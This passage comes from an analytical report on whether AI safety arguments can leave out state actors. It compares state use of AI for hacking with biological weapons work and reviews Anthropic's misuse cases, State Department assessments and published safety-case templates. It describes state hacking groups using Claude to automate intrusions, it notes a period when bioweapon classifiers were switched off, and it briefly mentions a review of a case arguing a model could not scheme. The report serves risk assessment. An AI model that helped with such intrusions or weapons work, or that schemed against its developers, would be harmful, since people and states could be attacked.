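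The five cases are also a skewed sample, because Anthropic was already looking for people who used Claude from unsupported regions. It banned both toxin researchers for breaking its rules on location. A scientist doing identical research in a supported country would not have broken those rules, and Anthropic would have been less likely to notice them. The cases therefore cannot show that risky biology is more common among scientists in unsupported countries.

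The safeguards also affected what Anthropic could see. The avian influenza researcher used weak models, and the chikungunya team's platform sent some requests to other companies. Anthropic's records therefore show what these users did with the help still available to them. With unrestricted access to a stronger model, they might have asked for more and received much more. Price may also have influenced which models they used, since weaker ones usually cost less.

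Two days before Anthropic's disclosure, Google reported a different sort of user. According to Capital FM, this person had tried to use Gemini to get a complete guide to making weaponised biological agents, and stated the purpose openly, as did some of the ChatGPT users in the Wall Street Journal's investigation. Anthropic thinks openly malicious users are probably not very sophisticated, since a skilled weapons scientist can ask for the same help as part of a plausible medical project.

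A company will mostly find amateurs if it searches for explicitly violent requests and mostly scientists if it investigates foreign research institutions. That week, Google had published at least one example of potential misuse of its products for biological weapons, though with much less detail. This weakens Anthropic's statement that, to its knowledge, no company had yet published such evidence.

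News coverage does little to corroborate the five cases, because the reports by The Next Web, Capital FM and The Free Press Journal rely on Anthropic's account and on interviews with its staff. Only someone with independent information could confirm the cases, such as another developer whose model received the redirected requests or a government that knew about the laboratories.

Publication is also voluntary, so other companies that see similar activity don't have to disclose it. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, praised Anthropic for finding and publishing the cases. But he wrote on LinkedIn that no US policy requires developers to assess their models for biological risks to national security.

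### What Anthropic says about capable teams

The five cases, like the records of banned hacking accounts, do not directly measure uplift. Anthropic's assessments of its own models address uplift by estimating what a capable team could do with each one.

The answer changed considerably during 2026. In February, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet help well-resourced actors produce novel chemical or biological weapons. It rated the overall risk from such weapons low, "but with substantial uncertainty", and the risk from known weapons very low but not negligible.

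In June, Anthropic published a system card, a document describing a new model's abilities and risks, for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but concluded that the model had not reached CB-2, the company's threshold for novel weapons. In September, it reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 5.5.

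A model can provide significant uplift and still fall short of CB-2. For example, it could save a well-funded team months of work without replacing the world-leading specialist the team needs, or it could help the team make a weapon that would do far less damage than COVID-19.

The June statement is stronger evidence about capable attackers than any of the five biological cases. It concerns a more powerful model, as none of those cases involved a Mythos-class model, and it contradicts the idea that well-resourced teams have little to gain from AI. But it is the developer's own judgement about a model with its safeguards removed, and it does not describe anything a real team has done.

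Outsiders have reviewed at least part of this work. Homeland Security News Wire's *Ending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research* lists SecureBio's review of the unredacted chemical and biological section of the February Risk Report, a review SecureBio describes as the first of its kind. It covered Claude Opus 4.6, so it cannot confirm Anthropic's later statements about Mythos 5 or the five cases.

### Suspected state weapons programmes

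Whether capable teams are a realistic concern also depends on which governments want biological weapons. The US State Department (2025) publishes its judgements on this in an annual report on arms-control compliance. The April 2025 edition covers events in 2024. It assesses four countries' compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons:

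- **Russia** has an offensive programme and is violating the treaty. The United States believes that Russia inherited the Soviet programme and continued it, and can produce and deploy biological agents for a range of military purposes.
- **North Korea** has a dedicated national programme and is violating the treaty. It can produce bacteria, viruses and toxins for military use and can genetically engineer biological products.
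- **Iran** has not abandoned its intention to research biological agents for offensive purposes. It could use legitimate medical and defensive research to produce lethal agents if its leaders asked for them, but the United States does not know whether they have ordered officials to keep that option open.
- **China** had an offensive programme from the 1950s until at least the late 1980s. The United States lacks the information to tell whether China fully eliminated it, and is concerned about toxin research at Chinese military medical institutions.

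These are the conclusions of one government, which is a rival of all four. *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, states that China has consistently supported the complete prohibition and destruction of all weapons of mass destruction. The State Department says it may provide more information in classified form, so it may have better evidence than it has published. *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game*, from the Federation of American Scientists, criticised an earlier edition of the department's report for making accusations with little evidence.

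The biological assessments mention AI only once, in the entry on China. The State Department judges that China "probably is capable of" using publicly available AI tools to advance work with possible weapons applications. This is a claim about capability rather than actual use, and a weak one, since the same is probably true of any country with good biologists and internet access. The Washington Times (2025) went further, reporting that China's military "is using artificial intelligence as part of the effort".

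The entries on Russia and North Korea, the only two countries the State Department says have offensive programmes today, do not mention AI. This does not show that their weapons scientists avoid it. The assessments cover 2024, when the available models were much weaker, and a government that had observed such use would have good reasons not to reveal it.

The compliance assessments and Anthropic's cases may not be independent evidence for each other. In the venom case, Anthropic was concerned partly because international compliance assessments had already raised the possibility that the country would use AI and the same class of toxins for biological weapons. The case therefore cannot independently confirm those assessments.

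## Why would states use AI for hacking more readily than for biological weapons?

AI companies have caught hackers using their systems, apparently on behalf of several governments, but no public case shows a state weapons programme using AI to develop a biological weapon. Secrecy may explain part of the difference. Governments also have reasons to hack every day, and current AI systems can do much more of the work in hacking than in making a biological weapon.

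### What states gain in peacetime

An AI tool that speeds up intelligence collection is immediately useful to a spy agency, because governments want to know what other governments are planning and such information soon goes out of date. A stolen mailbox shows a ministry's plans only up to the date of the theft, so the agency has to keep its access or break in again. There is also a lot to collect. According to Anthropic, the Russian operation GTG-20006 took mail and drone designs, copied conversations from hijacked WhatsApp accounts, and redirected hotel guests' internet traffic. Many of its targets, including a Southeast Asian government body concerned with shipping, were in countries Russia is not at war with.

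Unlike hacking, biological weapons have no everyday use for states. In *Pathogens as Weapons*, Koblentz (2004) lists their main drawbacks as delayed effects, sensitivity to the weather, the risk of infecting friendly forces and long-term contamination. He still argues, against the common view, that they have some military value. An attacker could avoid some of the drawbacks by vaccinating its troops or choosing a disease that doesn't spread between people. A weaker state might then use the weapon to disrupt a stronger enemy's supply lines, or to capture a city without destroying it.

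Most of these uses are in war, and they favour the side that starts it. Koblentz concludes that biological weapons appeal mainly to states that are deeply dissatisfied with their position and willing to use violence to change it. Few states fit that description, but almost any state can use the secrets it gets by hacking another.

Nuclear weapons are useful in peacetime because they deter attacks. Koblentz thinks biological weapons are a poor deterrent, though people have often called them the "poor man's atomic bomb". An enemy that knows which disease to expect can prepare vaccines and drugs, so the owner has to keep the weapon secret, but a weapon can't deter an enemy that doesn't know about it. During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had missiles with chemical and biological warheads ready to fire if a nuclear weapon hit Baghdad. Israel and the United States learned of this plan only in 1995, so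 it can't have influenced their decisions during the war.

Horowitz and Narang (2014), in *Poor Man's Atomic Bomb?*, compared which countries had pursued or possessed nuclear, chemical and biological weapons over time. Countries that sought one kind generally sought the others too, which would be surprising if biological weapons were just a cheap substitute for nuclear ones. Countries that acquired nuclear weapons then became less interested in the other two, and some gave them up. This suggests that biological weapons add little for a state with a better deterrent. But this is only a general pattern, since Russia and North Korea, the two countries that the US State Department accuses of running offensive biological programmes today, both have nuclear weapons.

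Biological weapons have some possible peacetime uses. Yassif, Korol and Kane suggest that a state might secretly use a disease to damage another country's economy and deny responsibility. Their article appears in *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, a collection of essays that the Nuclear Threat Initiative commissioned from Bertherat, Krasny and colleagues. A government can also use a toxin to kill one person, as European governments say happened to Alexei Navalny. Such operations are much rarer than espionage, and an assassin needs only a small amount of a known poison.

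### Who gets hurt, and who retaliates

Hackers who want information can usually choose which networks to enter, and they seldom need self-spreading malware, which can get out of hand. Koblentz explained on the website Rorotoko that an attacker needs only a small amount of germs because they multiply inside their victims. If the disease is contagious, that multiplication also makes it very hard to control.

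Curran and Eyal, also in the collection, argue that this makes the worst pandemic weapons useless to states. A germ that spread easily and killed many of the people it infected would probably reach the attacker's own citizens and leaders, even if the attacker released it on the other side of the world. No government that cared about either would use it. If other governments know this, they won't believe a threat to use it, and they have no reason to build a similar weapon in response.

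A state could try to protect itself by developing a vaccine before using a biological weapon. Curran and Eyal reply that even if the vaccine protected 97% of the population, the other 3% might die, or three million people in a country of 100 million. They accept that a government might still take that risk if its people faced destruction or if its vaccine were nearly perfect.

The danger that a biological weapon could spread back to the state that owns it doesn't always deter states. The Soviet Union developed a smallpox weapon even though smallpox is contagious and often fatal, though the existence of a vaccine may have made the risk seem acceptable. Toxins don't pose this danger, and anthrax hardly does, because it rarely spreads between people. The danger is therefore a good reason to expect states to avoid pandemic weapons, but a much weaker reason to expect them to avoid biological weapons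 altogether.

Hacking and biological attacks both offer some deniability. Koblentz describes biological weapons as relatively easy to develop in secret and well suited to covert attacks, because nothing about the disease identifies the attacker. His examples include the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States, which the FBI had not solved when he wrote. The FBI later concluded who had sent them, so investigators can sometimes trace such an attack.

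A natural outbreak could hide a biological attack, or a government could mistake it for one. Nautilus Institute's *Asia-Pacific Perspective on Biological Weapons and Nuclear Deterrence in the Pandemic Era* warns that such confusion could lead to nuclear escalation. A state known to have a biological weapons programme might face retaliation for an outbreak it did not cause.

Hacking and biological weapons differ more in what happens to a state that gets caught. The American and British governments publicly attribute the hacking group Midnight Blizzard to Russian intelligence, yet Anthropic's findings suggest that its hackers were still working in 2026.

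Governments have reacted much more strongly to weapons that could kill many people. In August 1998, the United States fired cruise missiles at a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan because officials believed it was helping al-Qaeda develop chemical weapons. Koblentz uses the case to show how a government might respond to a suspected biological threat, which could be even more lethal. Hackers who shut down a power grid could also provoke retaliation, so the low risk of retaliation applies more to espionage than to sabotage.

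### The Biological Weapons Convention

Treaties ban biological weapons, but no similar treaty forbids governments to spy on each other's computers. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, also bans states from making or keeping biological weapons.

The treaty reflects a strong moral taboo. Bentley, another contributor to the collection, argues that disgust at the deliberate spread of disease leads governments to reject biological weapons as uniquely immoral. Other scholars think governments avoid these weapons mainly because they are not very useful. The two explanations are hard to separate, because both predict that states will rarely use biological weapons. Bentley points out that the second explanation is weaker if the weapons are as useful as writers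 like Koblentz believe.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system. It also permits research, and work for peaceful or protective purposes, without defining these terms. A laboratory developing a vaccine may need the same germs and equipment as one developing a weapon. Koblentz reports that negotiations to strengthen the treaty stopped in 2001, after the United States rejected a draft agreement. American officials thought the draft was too weak to detect secret weapons work but intrusive enough to expose confidential information.

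The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. The programme was more secret than the Soviet nuclear weapons programme, and its size and sophistication became public only in the 1990s.

Soviet leaders struggled to stop their country's biological weapons programme. In May 1990, Mikhail Gorbachev issued a secret decree to halt Biopreparat's weapons research, development and testing. Koblentz describes how General Yury Kalinin, the head of Biopreparat, inserted a loophole that let the organisation keep funding all its activities. Kalinin then kept the decree from the directors of Biopreparat's institutes, who could act on it only on orders from headquarters, and those orders never came. The decree's main effect was to make Biopreparat hide its work better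 from civilians in the Kremlin.

A ban can drive a weapons programme into hiding instead of ending it. Koblentz suggests that treaties may have encouraged the Soviet Union's biological weapons work, since it began new efforts after each of the Geneva Protocol and the Biological Weapons Convention. This might be because a country gains more from a banned weapon if its rivals have given theirs up.

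Bertherat and colleagues' collection cites a study of the 44 countries suspected of pursuing biological weapons since 1915. It concluded that 23 had or probably had a programme at some point, three only considered one, and 18 never had one. Most of the 23 had abandoned their programmes by the time they joined the Convention, so Biopreparat doesn't show that the Convention failed everywhere.

These figures also show that suspicions are often wrong. Koblentz reports that the number of countries suspected of developing biological weapons rose from four in 1972 to thirteen by 2002. But if about 40% of all suspected countries never had a programme, some of that increase may have come from false accusations.

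Because states hide biological weapons programmes carefully, the lack of public cases involving AI is weak evidence that they don't use it. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that a secret programme uses AI. If outsiders would have only a 5% chance of discovering its use of AI within a year, a year without reports should lower the estimate to about 49%. If the chance of discovery were 60%, as might be true for a busy hacking group, the estimate should fall to about 29%.

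A state might also stop short of making a weapon. Paxton, in the same collection, describes a strategy called hedging, in which a country develops civilian technology that it could later use for weapons. He knows of no evidence that any state has deliberately done this in biology. If one did, its use of AI would look like ordinary medical research.

### Speed, laboratories and labour

A hacker often learns within minutes whether an attack has worked and can then try something else. GTG-20006 automated this cycle by having AI agents rebuild those of its programs that had been detected. Attackers can also work from rented servers.

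Biological weapons programmes have taken years to learn comparable lessons. In *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes how Soviet leaders asked an institute called Vector to mass-produce smallpox. Vector had experienced virologists and a director who was an expert on smallpox, but its staff could not do it until the weapon's original developers came to train them. Even then, it took five years, and after four years their new process was still producing less virus than the older method.

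The American biological weapons programme started with scientists from leading universities, who took about 20 years to learn how to work with its agents. The government spent an estimated $700 million over 27 years and got a small arsenal of bombs. The Soviet programme lasted about 60 years and cost billions of dollars. It turned known diseases into weapons but, according to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, never achieved its later goal of making weapons from newly engineered ones.

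Koblentz presents the technical obstacles as easier to overcome. He estimates that turning a germ into a weapon takes two to three years, and notes that Iraq went from research to production in five. The disagreement may be partly about what counts as success, since a country can produce a dangerous germ long before it has a reliable weapon, and it cannot fully test the weapon's effects without experimenting on huge numbers of people.

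Most governments can afford a facility for producing biological weapons. An American government estimate from 1993 put the cost of a simple production plant at $10 million, and in 1999 a US defence agency spent $1.6 million building a small facility that could have produced biological agents. Money is therefore not the main difference from hacking. A biological programme also needs a site and trained staff, and an accident or an informant can expose it, whereas a hacking unit can replace a discovered server within hours.

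Hacking is also mostly work that software can do. Even before current AI systems, programs could search for exposed passwords much faster than people. Anthropic describes a criminal whose automated system downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched their code for passwords and digital keys. AI extends this automation to tasks that used to require judgement, such as working out how an unfamiliar network is set up.

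Weapons biology involves planning and data analysis, which AI can speed up, but someone still has to grow, handle and test living material. If AI does a share f of a project's work s times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the project takes this fraction of its original time:

(1 − f) + f/s

The same AI system could speed up hacking much more than biological work if it can do a larger share of the hacking. Suppose AI works ten times as fast as people. If it can do 90% of a year-long hacking project, the project would take a little over two months. If it can do only 30% of a year-long biological project, that project would still take almost nine months. These percentages are invented, and the calculation assumes that each task has to wait for the one before it.

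### Profit

Criminals can make a living from hacking by selling stolen data, demanding a ransom or charging others for access to a network. Anthropic found that one suspected affiliate of the data-theft collective ShinyHunters ran an online shop for stolen payment cards. Another claimed that two companies it had broken into and extorted paid it $2,000 and $5,000 in bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting security flaws.

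This income supports a large population of attackers who practise constantly, buy and sell tools, and quickly copy methods that work. When AI makes hacking easier, it therefore helps thousands of people who are already attempting attacks. States can also hire these experienced attackers.

Biological attacks have no comparable market, because a released disease gives the attacker nothing to sell, whereas a stolen database is worth something to many buyers. Extortion is also difficult, because convincing the victim that the weapon exists could give the authorities time to prepare. Koblentz similarly argues that weapons that depend on surprise are poorly suited to blackmail by states.

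People made money from South Africa's chemical and biological weapons programme, which ran from 1981 to 1993, by defrauding their own government. Koblentz reports that the military committee in charge approved large payments for work its members didn't understand.

Criminals are not a major group of biological attackers, so most of the concern is about states and a few ideological groups or individuals. Terrorists with ordinary political aims would risk losing their supporters if they spread a disease among civilians. Koblentz therefore expects interest mainly from extreme religious groups that want mass casualties. When he wrote, very few groups had wanted to use biological weapons on a large scale, and none had built a weapon capable of it.

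Yassif, Korol and Kane cite a claim that there were once 3,000 named apocalyptic groups. That number is a poor measure of the risk, because a group can expect the end of the world without wanting to cause it. But a single capable group could do enormous harm, so the lack of a market reduces the number of attempts without making each one less dangerous.

### Heavy use and large uplift

A state can use AI heavily without gaining much from it per person. Suppose a government hacking unit has 100 operators who break into 200 organisations a year without AI and 300 with it. The unit gains 100 break-ins, or one per operator. A lone activist who goes from no break-ins to ten gains ten times as much as each operator, but only a tenth as much as the whole unit. Fifty such activists would add five times as many break-ins as the unit.

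State hackers can put AI to use quickly because they already have operators, targets and people to study what they steal. Weaker attackers have fewer of these and may gain more from a system that supplies the skills they lack. Anthropic says that AI has closed the gap in labour and tools between state operations and individual hackers. The case of the activist who did the work of a team fits that claim, but it is not yet a general finding, since Murray and colleagues found no consistent pattern in whether weak or strong attackers gained more.

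In biology, the people who can use AI most heavily might also gain the most from it, because laboratory advice is more useful to people who can already do the work. The novices in the trial by Hong and colleagues got little clear benefit from it, but a trained team could try the same advice the next day. In hacking, an AI agent can carry out a step for someone who doesn't understand it.

Vector's experience gives this idea some support. Skilled virologists failed on their own but succeeded with help from people who had done the work before, so even trained scientists can lack specialised knowledge. However, the visiting experts taught them in person. An AI adviser could explain a method, but not guide someone's hands or supply details that the original team never wrote down.

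Developers' own assessments also suggest that AI could help trained teams. The clearest example is Anthropic's June statement that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Zhang reports that in February the company already could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic's best judgement was that the model could not do this for novel weapons, but the company lacked the evidence to be sure.

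A laboratory trial comparing trained teams with and without AI would be much better evidence than a developer's judgement. It would have to test work the teams did not already know how to do, because AI can add little to a task that someone has mastered.

If AI helps trained teams most, the biggest gains may go to countries with good biologists but little experience of making weapons, because the few programmes with decades of experience would have less to learn. Paxton cites research showing that most biological weapons programmes between 1915 and 2015 were small and unsophisticated, so the less experienced group has historically been much larger.

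AI might also help where secrecy stops a programme's teams from sharing what they know. A model running on the programme's own computers could answer general scientific questions without revealing the programme to anyone else. It could provide another team's findings only if the programme gave it that team's records, which would create a new security risk.

### Which differences will last?

| Difference | Likely to last? | What could change it |
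|---|---|---|
| States can benefit from hacking every day | Yes | Very little, while governments keep secrets on computers |
| Criminals can profit from hacking but not from biological attacks | Yes | A state or rich group that pays outsiders to develop a weapon |
| States risk more by being caught with biological weapons | Probably | Weak responses to a proven violation of the Convention |
| A contagious weapon can harm its owner | Less certain | Much better vaccines |
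| Biological work gives slower feedback | Partly | Laboratories that run many experiments at once |
| AI can do less of the work in biology | Least likely | AI systems that control laboratory equipment |

Automated laboratories could weaken the last two differences. If an AI system could plan an experiment, run it with robots and use the results to plan the next one, it would do much of the work that people now do by hand. Novices might benefit most at first, because the system would replace skills that trained teams already have. But states could build or buy such laboratories more easily than a lone attacker, and could hide them from outside scrutiny.

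Automation would not remove every delay. Robots can run more experiments at once, but cells still take time to grow and infections still take days to develop. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that new laboratory technology also creates new problems that take new expertise to solve. That was a reasonable lesson from earlier technologies, but it may become less reliable if AI systems learn to solve those problems too. The systems of 2026 are considerably more capable than the ones she was writing about.

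Better vaccines normally protect people and make a biological attack less worthwhile, but Curran and Eyal point out that a government confident of protecting its own population has less reason to avoid a contagious weapon. AI could add to this danger if it helped one country develop an excellent vaccine in secret. That country would still have to vaccinate most of its people without other governments asking why.

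Automation could also make secret programmes harder to discover. Much of what outsiders learned about past programmes came from people who left them. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a major Soviet weapons institute, defected to Britain in 1989, and Biopreparat's former deputy director, Kenneth Alibek, went to the United States in 1992. Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, fled to Jordan in 1995. A programme that needed fewer scientists would have fewer potential defectors, so states could rely more on AI in biology without leaving more public evidence.

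## When can a safety argument leave state actors out?

A developer can leave states out of a claim about total risk only if there is good evidence that they add little to it, and otherwise has to narrow the claim. There are four possible grounds for leaving states out:

- Little gain: a state could do nearly as much harm without the model.
- Rare attempts: states hardly ever try to cause the harm in question.
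- No defence: the developer has no realistic way to stop a state.
- Someone else's job: a government or another body is responsible for stopping states.

Little gain and rare attempts are both claims about low risk. In the formula for added harm, little gain means that AI hardly changes a state's chance of success, and rare attempts means that the number of attempts per year is close to zero. Either can justify leaving states out of the total, but only if the change in the chance of success or the number of attempts is small compared with the damage a state could do.

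A developer that leaves state actors out of its safety argument because it cannot defend against them, or because it believes others are responsible for stopping them, only limits what it promises. Neither reason shows how large the risk is, since a company that cannot stop a foreign intelligence service might be facing a trivial threat or its most serious one. Any harm that states cause still counts towards the total risk.

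The grounds for leaving states out are easy to confuse. A developer might say that it cannot stop states because they would use another company's model. This is a claim of little gain rather than no defence, because it means that the developer's own model adds nothing to what states could get elsewhere. In its February Risk Report, Anthropic estimated both the risk its models add beyond other companies' models and the risk if every developer had similar models and practices. Without the industry-wide estimate, each developer could leave states out by pointing to the others, and no developer's safety argument would cover states.

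### Two published examples

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out how a developer could argue that a model, even without safeguards, is not capable enough to create an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. The developer first chooses combinations of attacker, method and target. In the paper's worked example, a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst with up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend, looks for software flaws in critical infrastructure and tries to exploit them.

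The developer then tests the model on practice exercises in which the solver must find a piece of text hidden in a computer system, and compares the results with those of people at different skill levels working without the model. If the model does not raise the non-expert to the level of someone with one to three years of professional experience, the developer can claim that it provides no uplift in that combination.

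Goemans and colleagues list seven tiers of attacker, and the top two are states. The lower one spends millions of dollars and several months on an operation, while the higher one may spend up to $1 billion and take years. Goemans and colleagues don't work through an example for either tier. They advise developers to test at least the "easiest" attacks, reasoning that a model that can't help with those is unlikely to be dangerous in other ways.

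Leaving state actors out is reasonable for a very weak model, but skilled operators can sometimes use a model that beginners can't, because they notice and correct its mistakes. A state may also train a model further on a private collection of software flaws, so that it performs better than it did in the developer's tests. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge the problem of private data and suggest setting cautious thresholds to allow for it.

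Goemans and colleagues' definition of uplift also leaves out much of what a state might gain. They count uplift only if AI raises an attacker to a higher tier. The best-resourced states are already in the top tier, so no help from a model would count as uplift for them. If a smaller state used AI to carry out three times as many attacks at the same level of skill, that gain wouldn't count either. Goemans and colleagues leave larger and more frequent attacks to future research.

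Clymer and colleagues start from a model that is dangerous without safeguards, and their example covers only novices. They estimate the risk as:

Risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here, a is the number of attempts per year and D is the damage from a successful one. The chance of succeeding after spending time t is p(t), and f(t) describes how long novices are willing to keep trying. The integral gives the average chance of success across all attempts. The developer calculates this with and without the AI assistant and takes the difference. Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

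Adding a state to this model would change more than the numbers, because some of the safeguards depend on the attacker having little money. For example, the hypothetical developer buys jailbreaks on the black market if their price falls below what a novice might pay, but a government could pay more than a novice.

The developer's plan for emergencies also depends on novices being slow. Clymer and colleagues simulated what would happen if a universal jailbreak suddenly became available. In their example, the risk took three months to exceed the threshold, so a developer that responded within one month would act in time. A trained team that needed the answer to one difficult question could use the jailbreak the same day. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is hard to justify where a small number of requests can lead to serious harm.

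| Attacker class | Goemans and colleagues | Clymer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | One type worked through | Covered |
| Skilled individuals | Listed, but not worked through | Not covered |
| Criminal groups | Opportunistic criminals listed, but not worked through | Not covered |
| Terrorist groups | Not listed | Not covered |
| State-linked operators | States listed in two tiers, but not worked through | Not covered |
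| State weapons programmes | Not relevant to hacking | Not covered |

Both papers deal with stronger attackers by arguing that they would gain little from the model. Goemans and colleagues infer this from the model's failure at easy tasks, while Clymer and colleagues rely on experts' interpretation of capability tests. Neither paper offers evidence about what a state could do with a real model, so a developer cannot cite either one to justify leaving states out of a safety argument.

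Unclear scope is also a problem in safety cases for real systems. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review of Google DeepMind's argument that a model could not scheme, or secretly work against its developers. The top claim was very broad, although the company apparently meant it to cover only severe harm from misaligned AI. The reviewers could not tell whether the claim also covered people misusing a scheming model.

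### Do states gain little?

In hacking, a safety argument can most plausibly leave out the best intelligence agencies, because a commercial model might add little to their most difficult operations. They already have expert staff, knowledge of undisclosed software flaws and enough money to build their own tools.

But few state-linked groups are that capable, and even the best agencies have a limited number of skilled people. The espionage groups GTG-1002 and GTG-20006 used Claude to do work that would otherwise have taken their operators much longer. If a state uses the time it saves to attack more targets, the added harm can be large even if its chance of success against each target stays the same. A developer would therefore have to show that states gain little in both skill and the number of targets they can attack, and the public cases make the second claim hard to believe.

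Anthropic argued in February that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet help well-resourced teams make novel biological weapons. In one of its trials, experts with PhDs wrote protocols for reconstructing a difficult virus. The protocols contained an average of 5.6 critical failures, above the 1.8 that Anthropic required to rule out a dangerous level of help. Specialists who questioned the model for two days found that it sped up and broadened their research but did not consistently produce original ideas.

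Less reassuringly, the model scored 0.60 on questions about creative ways to engineer harmless organisms, compared with 0.14 for people with PhDs. Anthropic considers this test a weak signal because it is unclear what score would indicate danger. A state team might also need a model for speed more than for original ideas, since it can employ scientists to supply the ideas.

In June, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers, which weakened this reason for leaving state actors out. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that by August the company was "less confident" in one of its assessments of an unreleased model, because its most concrete tests no longer showed improvements in capability. Zhang quotes Anthropic's earlier warning that clearly ruling out the next capability threshold "may soon be difficult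 or impossible".

For weaker models, a developer can still make a good safety argument that attackers would gain little from using them. Anthropic gives some older and smaller models lighter protection because it believes they would contribute little catastrophic risk even if attackers had full access to them. If that is right, the argument covers states as well as novices, and the developer doesn't need to leave any attackers out of it.

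### Do states rarely try?

States hack constantly, so a safety argument about hacking in general cannot leave them out on the grounds that they rarely try. A developer could make the narrower claim that states rarely attempt destructive attacks in peacetime, such as shutting down a power grid, because the victim might retaliate.

However, an operator who breaks into a network to spy on it may later be able to sabotage it. A developer that sees a model helping someone explore a power company's network often cannot tell whether the operator intends to spy or to sabotage. A war could also quickly increase the number of destructive attacks, and a safety argument has to hold for as long as people can use the model.

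The number of attempts also depends on who counts as a state. Goemans and colleagues put companies that sell cyber intrusion services in the same tier as moderately resourced states, and Anthropic included commercial spyware vendors in its September report on misuse. Such a company may attack many targets for many governments. A safety argument that leaves out every attacker with a state's budget would also leave out these companies, even though their attacks are not rare.

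The rarity of attempts is a much better reason to leave state actors out of a safety argument in biology than in cyber. Anthropic argued in February that a catastrophe from a novel weapon would require a well-resourced group to defy international law, succeed in making the weapon and then release it, deliberately or by accident. The company thought each step was plausible but the whole sequence highly unlikely. It still made the threat a priority because the possible damage was very great, so it did not treat rarity alone as a reason to ignore well-resourced attackers.

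Attempts may also be more common than they appear. In the New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed Anthropic's September report before its release, called the findings "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. His description goes further than Anthropic's own account, so it is only weak evidence that states are already making such attempts.

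It is also unclear what counts as an attempt. If each of the two offensive programmes that the US State Department alleges counts as one attempt per year, there are two a year. If only a serious effort to make a pandemic weapon counts, there might be one in a decade or none. The definition also has to include programmes run by states that never intend to use the weapons, because dangerous agents can escape. Anthrax that escaped from a Soviet military facility in Sverdlovsk in 1979 killed at least 66 people.

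### Is the developer unable to stop them?

Anthropic's February Risk Report contains an unusually clear exclusion on this ground. The company said its ASL-3 protections do not aim to withstand state-sponsored programmes that specifically target Anthropic, for example by compromising an employee. It also excluded about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, as well as sophisticated insiders. It said that protecting the weights against these attackers would require more investment in security than it had made so far.

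Anthropic's exclusion does not clearly cover a government scientist who opens an account and asks Claude for help, because that person is not necessarily part of a programme that targets the company.

There is a good case for leaving state actors out of a safety argument about hacking, because an intelligence agency can create false identities, steal other customers' access and return after every ban. It may also be able to steal the model's weights.

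But developers can hinder attackers they can't stop completely, as Anthropic did when it banned GTG-1002's accounts. They can also withhold a model altogether. Zhang notes that Anthropic did this with its Mythos model because of concerns about hacking. "We cannot stop states" may therefore mean "we cannot stop states while selling this model to the public". A withheld model can still be stolen, but attackers lose the easiest way to use it.

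In biology, stopping states is often difficult because the safeguards would also hinder beneficial research. Anthropic said that extending its safeguards to every use relevant to novel weapons could seriously slow medical and other beneficial research. It was unsure whether any way of reducing the risk to a very low level would be worth that delay. This is a legitimate reason to accept some risk, since people can also die when a new treatment is delayed. But the developer still needs to estimate the risk from states to decide whether the benefit outweighs it, and knowing that states are hard to stop doesn't provide that estimate.

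### Is it someone else's job?

It would be unreasonable to expect an AI company to deter a foreign government by itself. Governments can do many things that a company can't, such as arrest hackers, impose sanctions, threaten retaliation and require power companies to fix their systems. They may also know about attack methods that they keep secret, which is one reason Goemans and colleagues recommend that developers work with national cybersecurity authorities.

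A developer that leaves state attackers to governments still has to look for state-linked users and report them. The developer may be the only one that can see an attack being prepared, and governments can't respond to misuse they don't know about.

The case for leaving state actors to other institutions is weaker in biology, because the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors and intelligence agencies have often misjudged which countries have weapons programmes.

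A developer may also rely on a government to control the government's own staff. Anthropic lets Americans with Secret or Top Secret clearances use models on isolated government networks without requiring its biological classifiers. It said it would serve as many authorised users as its capacity allowed, and noted that millions of people hold such clearances. It also said it did not currently monitor use of Claude Gov, a version that refuses fewer national security requests.

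Security vetting is a strong protection against foreign spies and obviously dangerous users, but it cannot show that the government itself will use the model safely. It also seems to miss dangerous employees sometimes. The FBI concluded that a US Army biodefense researcher sent the 2001 anthrax letters.

Anthropic has already had problems after leaving vetting to outside vendors. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, for 11 months, the company's biological classifiers did not run on the platforms it used to collect human feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access, and Anthropic said many of the vendors that vetted them could not have screened out even CB-1 attackers, who have only basic technical training. A developer that relies on someone else to stop attackers therefore needs to check that they are able to.

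### A numerical example

Anterola and colleagues recommend basing misuse thresholds on expected harm. The same approach can show how much harm a safety argument leaves out when it excludes state actors. The figures in the example below are invented, and the units of harm are arbitrary, so the totals for hacking and biology can't be compared.

| Attacker class | Attempts per year | Increase in chance of success | Harm per success | Added harm |
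|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber: novices | 1,000 | 0.02 | 1 | 20 |
| Cyber: criminals | 200 | 0.10 | 10 | 200 |
| Cyber: states | 50 | 0.10 | 60 | 300 |
| Biology: novices | 20 | 0.001 | 10,000 | 200 |
| Biology: skilled non-state groups | 1 | 0.01 | 10,000 | 100 |
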